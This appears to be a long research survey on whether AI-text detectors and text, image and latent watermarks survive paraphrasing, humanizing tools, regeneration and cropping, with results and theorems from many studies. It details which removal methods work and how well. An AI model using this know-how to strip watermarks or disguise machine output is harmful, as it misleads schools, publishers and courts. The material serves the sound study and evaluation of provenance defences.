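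Evading one detector is also different from writing like a person. Shill and Nandi cite StealthRL, a paraphraser that learned to evade several detectors at once and cut their average true-positive rate to 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues tried it on two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, and found no useful effect. StealthRL had learned weaknesses of the first set of detectors that the commercial ones did not share.

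### What humanizing tools do to a text

Companies now sell "humanizers", which rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested how well detectors work on such rewrites and how the rewriting affects facts. The detection test used 92 passages of US government prose. Language models rewrote each passage in a deliberately stereotypical AI style, and an open humanizing model then reworked the result in four versions. The true-positive rates in the table are for thresholds that flag 5% of the human originals.

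| Detector | AUROC, AI-styled text | AUROC, after humanizing | Caught, AI-styled text | Caught, after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 73% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 8% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 5% | 8% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 4% | 5% |
| RoBERTa detector | 0.435 | 0.661 | 4% | 20% |

Jev is a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options and gives a probability for each. The researchers asked it who had produced the text. Its AUROC of 0.864 implies that the total variation distance between humanized and human passages was still at least 0.47, a difference that Binoculars and RADAR mostly failed to detect. Humanizing made the text harder for Jev to recognise as machine-generated, but easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

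On the 38 passages from 2026, whose AI-styled versions came from GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. Removing line breaks and extra spaces lowered these to 0.31 and 0.30, so formatting was not the cause. Wang and colleagues don't know the cause, but the instruction to write flat, hedged and abstract prose may have contributed. These results may not carry over to ordinary machine text.

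Jev isn't ready to judge authors on its own, because at its natural cut-off of 0.5 it classified 24% of the human originals as AI-made. The researchers set the 5% thresholds on the same 92 human texts they tested, so the thresholds allow a comparison between detectors but don't predict performance on new texts. The audit also covers only one kind of prose, and some of the human originals may have been written with help from AI.

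To test whether facts survived rewriting, the researchers compared 33 AI-written texts with the output of 11 commercial tools, using a program to check numbers, dates, names and quoted passages. Of the 20 texts that contained any of these, each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35–65%. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases that weren't reported speech. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11–58%. The open humanizing model did better on the government prose, changing numbers or names in 6–11% of passages.

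These errors matter for the theory as well as for buyers. The convergence theorem of Ponde and colleagues assumes that every rewrite preserves the ideas, so a tool that alters them has more freedom to change the text's statistics than the theorem allows. Tools that evaded detection better tended to preserve facts less well, but the relationship was uncertain. The rank correlation was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes zero.

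A rewrite can score well for overall meaning despite this kind of damage. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a news text mentions criticism of the Metropolitan Police in 2016. After ten rounds of rewriting, the date became November 2018. The model that graded the rewrite gave it 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning, and both commercial detectors rated it 100% human.

### Where repeated rewriting ends

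Repeated rewriting does not necessarily bring text steadily closer to human prose. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase human-written sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the last result. The sentences settled into a two-step cycle, with each version closely resembling the one from two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this resemblance as 1 minus the average normalised edit distance between those versions, so 1 means an exact repeat. The value was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

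The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between four models or four instructions. Polishing and round-trip translation also produced cycles. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycles occur because such tasks are reversible, since a paraphrase of a paraphrase can be the original. Over the rounds, the texts also became more predictable to the models, and the models' alternatives became less varied. This may be partly due to the method, which generated ten candidates each time and kept the most probable one.

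A model that has to reword a sentence each time can alternate between two versions forever, and different starting sentences can end in different pairs. The random walk in the convergence theorem avoids such cycles because it can leave a sentence unchanged. Increasing predictability also suggests that the text isn't converging on human writing, which tends to be less predictable than the output of tuned models.

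Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase the first sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in succession. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. The end point depended on the rewriter. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

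Random sampling kept the chains producing new sentences for much longer. Alternating between instructions or models added variety too, but some sentences still came back. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 rounds, although sentences inside them did. Geng and colleagues note that a chain settles into a single distribution only if it can't get trapped in separate groups of texts and doesn't cycle, and neither condition is guaranteed for a language model. Their results therefore leave open whether the chains converge under random sampling.

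Repeated rewriting by one model can give different texts the same style. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Texts that began with different levels of certainty, emotion and balance converged on moderate confidence, muted feeling and an analytical structure. In a test with a news article, an average of 8.8 of 26 facts survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The model was told to pass on the important parts, so some loss was to be expected, and the chains are closer to repeated summarising than to paraphrasing.

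If texts of different origins all ended up in one machine style, TV(KM, KH) would be small and TV(KH, H) would be large. None of these three studies ran detectors on its final texts or compared them with human rewrites, so the remaining distance is unknown.

### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary paraphrasers leave their own traces in the text. They raised some detectors' scores, made human text look more like machine text and, over many rounds, settled into predictable patterns. The strongest counterevidence is that output from a rewriter with little assistant training can look human to good commercial detectors. These findings are compatible, because such a rewriter may leave fainter traces that those detectors have not learned to recognise.

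To find out, researchers would need matched human and machine texts that cover the same content, and would have to put both through the same rewriters for one, two, five or more rounds. The rewriters should change both classes by similar amounts, which did not happen in Perrone and Romano's work. Researchers should set each detector's threshold on unrewritten human texts and report how many rewritten human texts it flags. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 human texts. With the 92 in the audit of humanizing tools, a 1% rate would amount to less than one false alarm.

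The detectors would also need to be retrained on the rewriters' output at each round and tested separately on rewriters they had not seen. None of the experiments above did this. Success on familiar rewriters would show that their output still differs from human writing, while success on unfamiliar ones would show that rewriters share detectable traits. The second result matters more to a school or publisher that can't know which tool someone used.

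A detector's failure would be weaker evidence than its success. The case for convergence would be strong only if accuracy fell towards 50% over successive rounds and stayed there as researchers added training data and stronger detectors. The rewritten texts would also have to keep the original facts, or the experiment would measure how far a tool can drift from the original.

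## Can a text watermark be removed without spoiling the text?

Rewording gradually removes the evidence of a watermark. Under two assumptions, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that an editor who makes enough changes can remove nearly all of this evidence without lowering the text's quality. The theorems on bounded change, however, guarantee that the watermark survives a limited amount of editing. To find out which result better describes real editing, researchers have to measure how much rewriting it takes to hide a watermark and how that rewriting affects the text.

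### Two findings from 2023

Sadasivan and colleagues had two small language models write news passages of about 300 tokens with the green-list watermark. A machine paraphraser then reworded each passage up to five times, each time starting from the previous version. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of passages the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Paid raters gave 89% of the paraphrases from DIPPER, a machine paraphraser, at least 4 out of 5 for grammar and text quality, and 70% at least 4 for preserving the content.

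In the same year, the team that designed the green-list watermark had people paraphrase marked text thoroughly. The detector still found the mark after 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The team attributed this to short runs of the original words, which paraphrases tend to keep and which add up in a long text.

The two tests used different lengths, thresholds and paraphrasers, but a rough calculation allows a comparison. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 requires a z-score of about 4.3, and a rate of 1% requires about 2.3. Since z grows with the square root of the length, paraphrases that reach 4.3 at 800 tokens would average about 2.6 at 300. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 60% of the 300-token paraphrases. Sadasivan and colleagues' detector caught 80.7% of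 passages paraphrased once by DIPPER and 54.6% of those paraphrased once by Llama-2-7B-Chat. One thorough rewrite by a person therefore seems to have weakened the watermark about as much as one by a machine, although the two teams used different models and watermark settings.

Repeated paraphrasing accounts for most of the remaining gap. Detection fell below 50% after two rounds and below 20% after five. A detection rate of 9.7% corresponds to an average z-score of about 1.0. If longer texts kept the same share of the signal after the same paraphrasing, a detector would need about 1,500 tokens to catch half of them at a 1% false-positive rate, and about 5,200 at a rate of one in 100,000. Sadasivan and colleagues found that detection after repeated paraphrasing was close to guessing at 50 or 100 tokens. An attacker who could see the detector's score and kept the lowest-scoring version of each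 passage reduced detection to 4.0%.

The ratings show some loss of quality. A score of 4 meant minor damage, and only 35% of the paraphrases received a perfect score. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share rated at least 4 for content fell from 92% after the first round to 80% after the fifth. Sadasivan and colleagues did not report ratings separately for the passages the detector missed, so it is unclear whether those were also the most damaged.

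### Could edited texts still be traced?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada et al., ACL 2025) tested both assumptions behind the random-walk theorem: that a series of small edits soon makes a text independent of its starting point, and that an attacker can tell whether each edit preserves the text's quality.

The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles, averaging about 650 words. The prompts ranged from "Write a 500-word story" to a paragraph of detailed requirements. The researchers used three watermarks: the green-list scheme; SIR, which chooses its green lists by the meaning of the preceding words; and Adaptive, which marks only words where the model had more than one likely option. They tried seven kinds of edit, from replacing one word to rewriting the whole document, and allowed 100 to 1,000 steps depending on the edit's size.

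To test the first assumption, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt and edited one of them. They then showed a language model both original answers and an edited version, and asked which answer the version came from. If the edited text no longer depended on the walk's starting point, the model would have been right half the time. Each test covered about ten versions from one walk, and a single inconsistent answer counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-70B passed 4,502 of the 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the other 53. In a harder version with 500 sentence-level edits and the most detailed prompts, the strongest model still matched every text to its original.

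These results limit how far the walks can have mixed. If the walks from both originals had come within a total variation distance d of the same stationary distribution, no classifier could have traced a text to the correct original more than ½ + d of the time. Tracing was nearly perfect, so d must have been about ½ or more for at least one of the originals. The success rate that the theorem guarantees is proportional to 1 − d, so it would be at most about half the rate for a fully mixed walk.

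However, a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. In one example, after 108 sentence-level edits to an essay on space exploration, GPT-4o could no longer trace it reliably. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that a person could do so easily, because the essay still ended with the original's passage on NASA's Artemis programme. A green-list watermark depends on word choices, so that passage could keep its content after losing the mark. An editor that rewords sentences faithfully may never produce a different answer to the prompt, however long it runs, but it may still remove the watermark.

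### How good was the judge, and how often did the attack work?

To test the second assumption, Harel-Canada and colleagues had people compare 795 edited texts with their originals after 1, 10 or 20 edits. People preferred the original in 441 cases, or 55%. The researchers also checked how well AI judges predicted these preferences. The best, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of the human judgements, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both approving bad edits and rejecting good ones. It was too expensive for long attacks, so they used a cheaper judge. About a third of the edits this judge approved in the test were ones people had found worse than the original.

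The researchers counted a watermark as removed if the final detection score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. On average, this happened in 26.1% of the walks. The rate rose to 36.4% when they used the lowest score at any point in the walk, which assumes the attacker can see the detector's scores. Reviewers then compared up to 20 successful results from each combination of watermark and edit with the originals, and judged about 40% to be at least as good. Counting only those, the average success rate fell to 10.5%.

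Averages over the seven kinds of edit understate what a competent attacker could do, because an attacker would choose the most effective kind. The table gives averages for each watermark and the best result after human review. The paper's tables swap the scores of SIR and the green-list scheme, so it is unclear which of the two schemes the second row describes and which the third.

| Watermark | Removed, average over seven kinds of edit | Removed with quality preserved, average | Removed with quality preserved, best kind of edit |
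|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10.3% | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| SIR or green list | 43.8% | 16.7% | 48.6% |
| The other of those two | 24.3% | 10.2% | 22.7% |

The 48.6% success rate is for sentence-level edits. It is the share of walks that removed the mark (74.7%) multiplied by the share of results that reviewers approved (13 of the 20 they read, or 65%). With so few texts reviewed, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%, which would put the success rate between about 31% and 63%. All the texts in that group could still be traced to their originals, so the walks' failure to mix did not prevent removal.

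The Adaptive watermark was the hardest to remove, but it damaged the text even before any attack. Its texts averaged 16 grammatical errors, compared with about 4 in unmarked text from the same model, and one had random capital letters inside its words. Some of the errors arose because length limits cut texts off mid-sentence. The marked text could be so poor that an attack improved it.

Part of the disagreement with Sadasivan and colleagues about quality comes from the standard each team used. The 2025 reviewers counted a text as damaged whenever they preferred the original, while raters in the earlier work could give a paraphrase with minor flaws 4 out of 5. In the earlier work, 35% of paraphrases received a perfect score, close to the 40% that passed the stricter comparison in 2025. The teams asked different questions about different texts, but neither set of judgements suggests that removal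 usually leaves quality intact.

### What the theorem's authors can reply

Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to walks long enough to mix, so a walk that has not mixed after a few hundred edits does not contradict it. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that far longer walks might come close to the stationary distribution, but consider them impractical. The slowest kind of edit took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps on one text.

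Zhang and colleagues also note that their definition can allow a small loss of quality. An attacker writing spam may accept slightly worse text, and a reviewer's preference for the original doesn't show how much worse the altered text is. They expect judges to improve along with models. The judges in the 2025 experiments were mostly 2024 models, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough to sustain an attack.

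They are less willing to accept that checking a text is easier than writing one. They argue that language models learn to produce likely text and rarely see drafts with criticism attached, so the models can miss faults in fluent text. They also doubt that small edits connect all the good answers to a prompt. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one edit at a time would produce muddled mixtures of the two along the way, which a strict judge would reject. This objection matters for the theorem, which needs every good answer to be reachable, but less for an attacker, who only has to find a nearby version without the watermark.

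An attacker may not need the marked text at all. Harel-Canada and colleagues also scored unmarked essays and stories by GPT-4o, and the automatic judge gave them an average of 1.85. The marked texts averaged between 0.16 and 0.45, and the edited ones about 0.03. Anyone with access to GPT-4o could have got better text by asking for it than by editing. *Look It Up* (2026), which proposes a watermark for short texts, leaves heavy paraphrasing and manual rewriting out of its tests because someone able to do either could often generate unmarked text instead.

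Later papers do not always repeat these conditions. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) calls the result a "proven ceiling" on robustness to unbounded rewriting. The proof is valid, but the ceiling applies only when its assumptions are met.

### SynthID-Text and other recent tests

Google's SynthID-Text is of most practical interest because Google uses it in Gemini and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes it as a tournament. At each step, the scheme draws several candidate tokens from the model. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom score for each candidate in each round, and the candidate with the higher score advances. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them, and a high average indicates the mark. One version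 of the scheme preserves text quality but leaves a weaker mark, while another accepts some loss of quality for a stronger one.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how well Gemini's deployed watermark survives changes to the text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that Gemini reports only whether it found a watermark, without a score. Researchers therefore test the open-source version with their own settings, and their results differ widely even for unaltered text.

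*SAMark* (2026) tested the scheme on two collections of text at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector caught 99–100% of unaltered texts and 23–53% after three kinds of paraphrasing. In a test where the rewriting became more aggressive, the detection rate fell from 23.8% to 10.4%, while the rate for the paper's own meaning-based watermark stayed nearly constant. In one comparison by Ai and He, PASA had the highest detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate under every paraphrasing attack.

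*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) asked whether a court could rely on watermark evidence. In the configuration it tested, the SynthID-Text detector recognised only 20% of the marked texts before paraphrasing, classed the other 80% as uncertain, and had a false-positive rate of 5.4%. After one paraphrase, it recognised only one of the 59 texts it had first detected, and the green-list and Unigram detectors recognised none of theirs. The paper also cites a 2025 result in which detection of SynthID-Text fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

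The detection rate before paraphrasing was 20% in one study and 99% in another, because it depends heavily on the settings, text length and threshold. None of these figures can be taken as the detection rate for Gemini or Claude. But every test of paraphrasing found a large drop, so ordinary automated rewording is probably enough to hide the watermark in many texts of a few hundred words. These tests used automated rewriting, so they don't show how well the watermark survives ordinary human editing.

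Light changes do less harm to the mark. *DHMark* (2026) tested a watermark that anyone can verify with a public key. At 500 tokens, 80% of texts still passed verification after random deletions and 90% after random substitutions. At 1,000 tokens, an average of 99.6% passed across the changes tested. Lengthening the texts to 3,000 tokens brought no further improvement.

Few of these experiments reveal much about the quality of the rewritten text, but those that do suggest that crude methods harm it. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms removed the SynthID-Text watermark only moderately well, and that grammatical errors rose steeply once more than about 15% of the text had changed. In preliminary tests on tasks such as translation, *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found that paraphrased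 outputs were often poor. A translation has to match its source, so a paraphraser has little room to change the wording without introducing mistakes.

### Removal rates at a fixed loss of quality

The most useful missing measurement is the share of texts of each length from which an attacker can remove the watermark at a fixed loss of quality, as judged by human readers. Existing studies cover parts of this. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures text quality, the number of tokens needed for detection and resistance to tampering. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses texts of 300, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, three paraphrasers and up to nine rounds of paraphrasing. A combined experiment would also have human readers compare each cleaned text with its original, and would set the acceptable loss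 in advance, for instance that readers prefer the original no more than 60% of the time.

Length matters because a rewriter must remove a larger share of the watermark signal from a longer text. If 75% of the tokens are green, as in the 200-token example, the unedited z-score is half the square root of the length. To bring the average down to 2.3, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, a rewriter can leave at most 33% of the signal at 200 tokens, 16% at 800 and 8% at 3,200. Each fourfold increase in length halves the share that can remain. If heavier rewriting lowers quality, removal at a fixed loss of quality should become rarer as texts get longer. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on longer texts do not settle this, because the researchers could see the score and decide when to stop.

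The experiment would also need about 500 texts at each length to keep the standard error of a removal rate to about 2 percentage points. With 20 texts per combination, the 2025 review has a standard error of up to 11 points in the share of texts that preserved quality. Readers should also compare the cleaned texts with fresh answers from the attacker's own unmarked model. If the fresh answers are as good, the attacker gained nothing by removing the watermark, and a low removal rate would not show that the watermark stopped the attacker from getting unmarked text of the same quality.

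## Do compression and regeneration erase the signs in images and sound?

Rewording a text changes words that readers see, but a picture or a recording can be changed in ways that nobody notices. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and people rarely see a shift of 1% in each of them. Watermark designers and people who remove watermarks both make use of such changes. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures their size. At 40 decibels, the typical error is 1% of the range from black to white, and at 30 decibels it is 3.2%.

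*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes watermarks that software adds to a finished image from watermarks that a generator embeds while making the image. The best-known theorem on removal concerns the first kind.

### Adding noise and rebuilding

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. They can also clean up a picture that has had noise added to it. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this ability to attack watermarks. Their procedure, regeneration, adds random noise to a representation of the watermarked image, and a model then rebuilds a clean picture from the result. The representation can be the pixels themselves or a latent, the smaller array of numbers that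 many generators work on before a decoder turns it into pixels.

Suppose the mark moves the image by a distance of at most Δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The representation multiplies that distance by at most L, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Write r for LΔ/σ. Every detector that wrongly flags a share FPR of regenerated unmarked images then misses at least this share of regenerated marked ones:

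Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − r)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The bound holds for watermarks that nobody has invented yet, because the proof uses only the distance:

1. After the noise, the marked and unmarked versions are two clouds of equal spread whose centres lie at most LΔ apart.
2. Only the direction from one centre to the other helps to tell them apart, so the problem reduces to two bell curves r standard deviations apart.
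3. The rebuilding step is a channel, so by the data processing inequality it cannot restore the lost evidence.

| r = LΔ/σ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest error rate, both classes equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 31% |
| 2 | 37% | 16% |
| 4 | 95% | 2.3% |

A second theorem covers image quality. If a model can rebuild the noisy unmarked image to within some distance of the original, except with probability δ, it can do the same from the noisy marked image, except with probability at most e^(r²)·√δ. This bound is 2.7% for r = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The mark therefore makes rebuilding little harder, but the theorem doesn't guarantee good quality if the noise has already ruined the picture.

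The theorem needs a lot of noise to guarantee much, because Δ adds up over the whole image while σ applies to each number separately. A mark with a PSNR of 40 decibels in a 512 by 512 image has a Δ of about 0.01 × √786,432, or 8.9, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the noise is added directly to the pixels, r = 1 requires a σ of 8.9, almost nine times the full range of brightness. A latent representation can lower the required σ by shrinking the mark. Zhao and colleagues used noise levels between 0.10 and 0.57 in their diffusion experiments, so the representation would have to shrink such a mark more than tenfold for the theorem to guarantee much.

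In 2023, Zhao and colleagues watermarked 500 photographs and 500 generated images with each of four schemes and set the detection threshold to allow about 1% false positives. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the watermarks from three schemes, whose marked images had PSNRs of 38 to 42 decibels. The fourth, StegaStamp, changes the image far more (a PSNR of about 28 decibels), and only a diffusion model with a lot of noise removed its watermark. This fits the theorem, since a larger Δ requires more noise. But the removals at low noise probably reflect weaknesses of those detectors as well as the limit on all detectors.

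### What the rebuilt image depends on

Several later papers extend the argument to diffusion editing, in which a model redraws an image while keeping its subject. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mutual information between the hidden message and the noisy latent goes to zero as the noise increases. But the picture also disappears in that limit, so an editor who wants to keep it has to add less noise.

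Ni and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption: the rebuilt image depends on the noisy one only through high-level content, such as the layout of objects and the style. They also assume that the message is independent of that content. The data processing inequality then gives

I(message; rebuilt image) ≤ I(message; content) ≈ 0

This is the same chain as for the ideal rewriter of text, with visible content in place of meaning. The inequality is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. A rebuilt image that keeps some of the original's fine detail can also keep some of the mark. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) reaches the same bound by assuming that the attacker in effect draws a new image from the model. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) assumes an ideal process whose output keeps no specific information about the message.

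Experiments by Ni and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption. The team ran 500 watermarked images through Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator, without targeting the watermark.

| Watermark | Images whose whole message survived | Bits read correctly, all images | Bits expected if the other images gave pure guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 8% | 55.1% | 54% |
| TrustMark | 12% | 57.3% | 56% |
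| VINE | 20% | 60.4% | 60% |

The last column, which follows from the first, nearly matches the measured accuracy. So the process either kept a message whole or destroyed it almost entirely, and the origin of one VINE image in five could still be proved. The rebuilt images also had a PSNR of about 30 decibels relative to the marked ones. A picture redrawn from layout and style alone would be unlikely to match the original's pixels that closely, so the process must have preserved much more than content. Ni and colleagues reduced recovery to zero only when they used the watermark's own decoder to guide the rebuilding, and an outsider may not have that decoder.

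Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument with a proof sketch in *Vanishing Watermarks*. They report recovery of 7.4% to 24.5% after regeneration, compared with 92.5% to 96.4% after JPEG compression at quality 50. They call 7.4% of bits correct chance level, but guessing gets half of the bits right, so the figures may instead be the share of whole messages recovered. They also concede that a diffusion model might preserve a mark that is entangled with the picture's meaning.

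### The crop that the decoder could not read

An ordinary edit, made without a generative model, can make a watermark unreadable. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* tested a watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song built for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from pseudorandom codes. The generator starts from a latent of 16,384 random numbers, and the sign of each number carries one bit of a codeword. To read the watermark, the detector runs the generator approximately backwards and passes the recovered signs to an error-correcting decoder. About 10% of the signs are wrong even when the image is unedited.

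| Edit | Signs recovered wrongly |
|---|---|
| Noise, blur, changes of colour or contrast | at most 26% |
| JPEG at quality 15, with heavy visible damage | 32% |
| Shrinking to 312 pixels and enlarging again | 12.1% |
| Trimming the border and filling it with black | 16.7% |
| Trimming the border and enlarging the rest to full size | about 50% |

The decoder found the mark after every edit in the first two rows. The last edit removed 15 of the 512 pixels on each side and left the image looking almost the same, but the decoder never recovered the codeword in more than a thousand test cases.

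The paper connects this with its theorem that no binary code survives random changes to half of its symbols. But the theorem concerns an editor whose output is independent of the codeword, and the enlarged picture still shows nearly everything in the original. The other rows suggest that the mark was misaligned. Enlarging 482 pixels to 512 moves each point about 6% farther from the centre. Each latent number covers a square 8 pixels wide, so about 94% of the picture moves by more than half a square in at least one direction, and the detector reads the correct signs at the wrong positions.

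A detector could undo such an edit by shrinking the picture, adding a black border and decoding again. That would nearly reproduce the fourth row, where only 16.7% of the signs were wrong. The size of the crop would be unknown, so the detector would have to try many, and each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. Trying 1,000 alignments raises the evidence needed by at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, which is little for a codeword of 16,384 bits. The errors in this test therefore reflect a weakness of this decoder more than a loss of information.

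### Limits for marks planted in the latent

An image watermarked through its starting latent has no unmarked original that it must resemble. The same prompt with a different latent gives a different picture, so Δ can be very large and the theorem of Zhao and colleagues constrains such marks only weakly. In *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026) study how much information such a mark can carry if the generator stays fixed and its output keeps exactly the distribution it would have without a mark.

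Their clearest results are for a simplified generator in which each output number is the sum of a latent value, which the provider can choose, and noise that the generator adds. The latent values and the noise both follow bell curves. An attacker regenerates the output with the same generator, which keeps a share β of each number's variation and fills in the rest with fresh noise, so that the output statistics stay the same. If the latent has variance 4, the noise has variance 1 and the provider uses two bits of secret key per number, the capacity after L passes is

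C = ½ log₂ [5 / (5 − 3.75·β^(2L))]

The generator always adds its own noise, so β cannot exceed 0.894 here. At β = 0, the attacker ignores the image and draws a new one. The table gives the capacity, in bits per number, for the mildest possible regeneration and for one whose squared error is halfway between that of the mildest and that of a completely new image.

| Passes | Mildest regeneration (β = 0.894) | Halfway to a new image (β = 0.447) |
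|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.061 | practically 0 |

Repeated regeneration therefore drives every such mark towards zero, but a mark can be spread over many values in an image. If all 16,384 latent values behaved like the model, ten of the mildest passes would leave room for about 1,000 bits. Detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million needs about 20. Four of the harsher passes would leave about 14 bits, which is too few. These figures use illustrative variances, not ones measured from a real image generator. Jeon and colleagues prove that no one-pass regeneration within the same distortion does more damage than the one in their formula. For several passes, they prove the formula only for this kind of attack.

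Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, study what an attacker can gain from knowing the detector's boundary. A mark that outsiders cannot detect may still be easy to remove, because someone who knows that the signs of the latent numbers carry the message can push those numbers across zero. An earlier defence hid the boundary behind one secret transformation of the latent. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can submit a batch of images to the detector can reconstruct that transformation. Their scheme instead uses a new secret transformation for each image, and they prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better against it than random noise that is √2 times as strong.

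For a mark stored in signs, noise as large as the latent numbers themselves flips 25% of them, and noise √2 times as strong flips 30%. Even the most skilful attacker, if limited to changes as large as the weaker noise, can do no more damage than the stronger noise. Lee and Chang also report that their scheme withstood JPEG compression and regeneration. But the guarantee depends on how much the latent changes, not on how much the picture appears to change. Shifting the whole picture slightly can be almost invisible and still change the latent greatly, as the crop did.

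### Traces left by removal

Removing a mark can leave a new sign of tampering. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues compares regenerated marked images with regenerated unmarked ones, a distance written TV(KM, KH) in the notation for text. Someone who wants a cleaned image to pass as an ordinary one also needs TV(KH, H) to be small, because ordinary images have not been regenerated.

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate image classifier on the output of each of six watermark-removal methods. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, every classifier caught at least 99% of the processed images. A single classifier trained on all six methods caught 97.6%. They then ran five of the methods on 150 watermarked images each, using a latent watermark built from pseudorandom codes. They counted an image as close to its source if LPIPS, a learned measure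 of visible difference, was at most 0.35.

| Removal method | Mark removed | Close to the source | Escaped the classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker (optimises the pixels) | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ (regeneration guided by the picture's structure) | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration of Zhao and colleagues | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA (perturbs the latent) | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
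| Random walk of Zhang and colleagues | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

In a separate count, the method of Zhao and colleagues, which worked well in 2023 against marks added to finished images, removed the latent mark from only 2 of 186 images. It changed the images only slightly, with a median LPIPS of 0.066 against a limit of 0.35, so more noise might have removed more marks at an acceptable quality.

The classifiers detect that an image has been through a processing tool, which does not show that AI made it. Many of the processed images started as ordinary photographs and artworks, and a genuine photograph run through the same software would be flagged too. Goonatilake and Ateniese note that, for this kind of watermark, no efficient test of the image alone can tell whether the generated picture that went into the tool was marked or unmarked. Each classifier was also trained on many outputs of the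 method it was meant to detect, and the results do not establish that it would recognise a new method.

Images that evade one classifier can still carry detectable traces. When the researchers adjusted the outputs of CtrlRegen+ to evade its classifier, 99.97% did so, but a newly trained classifier separated the adjusted images from clean ones perfectly. They also steered the random walk towards images that two other classifiers would label as untouched. Of the 30 resulting images, the final classifier detected the 26 that had lost the mark and missed the four that had kept it.

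Better removers could still avoid leaving traces, and Goonatilake and Ateniese prove it for an idealised case. They divide an image into content s, which the remover must keep, and detail c, which it may change. The watermark is allowed to alter only the distribution of the detail. The remover applies one public random rule that replaces c without using the key, and the rule must meet two conditions:

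- every replacement stays within the permitted distortion;
- for each s, and for every possible key, the replaced details follow exactly the distribution that clean images with that content have.

The output then has the same distribution as clean images, so every detector, even one with the key and unlimited computing power, flags it exactly as often as it flags clean images. Both conditions hold, for example, when the detail includes a string of bits that are fair coin tosses in clean images and can be changed invisibly. A watermark may use a key to set these bits, and replacing them with fresh coin tosses restores the clean distribution.

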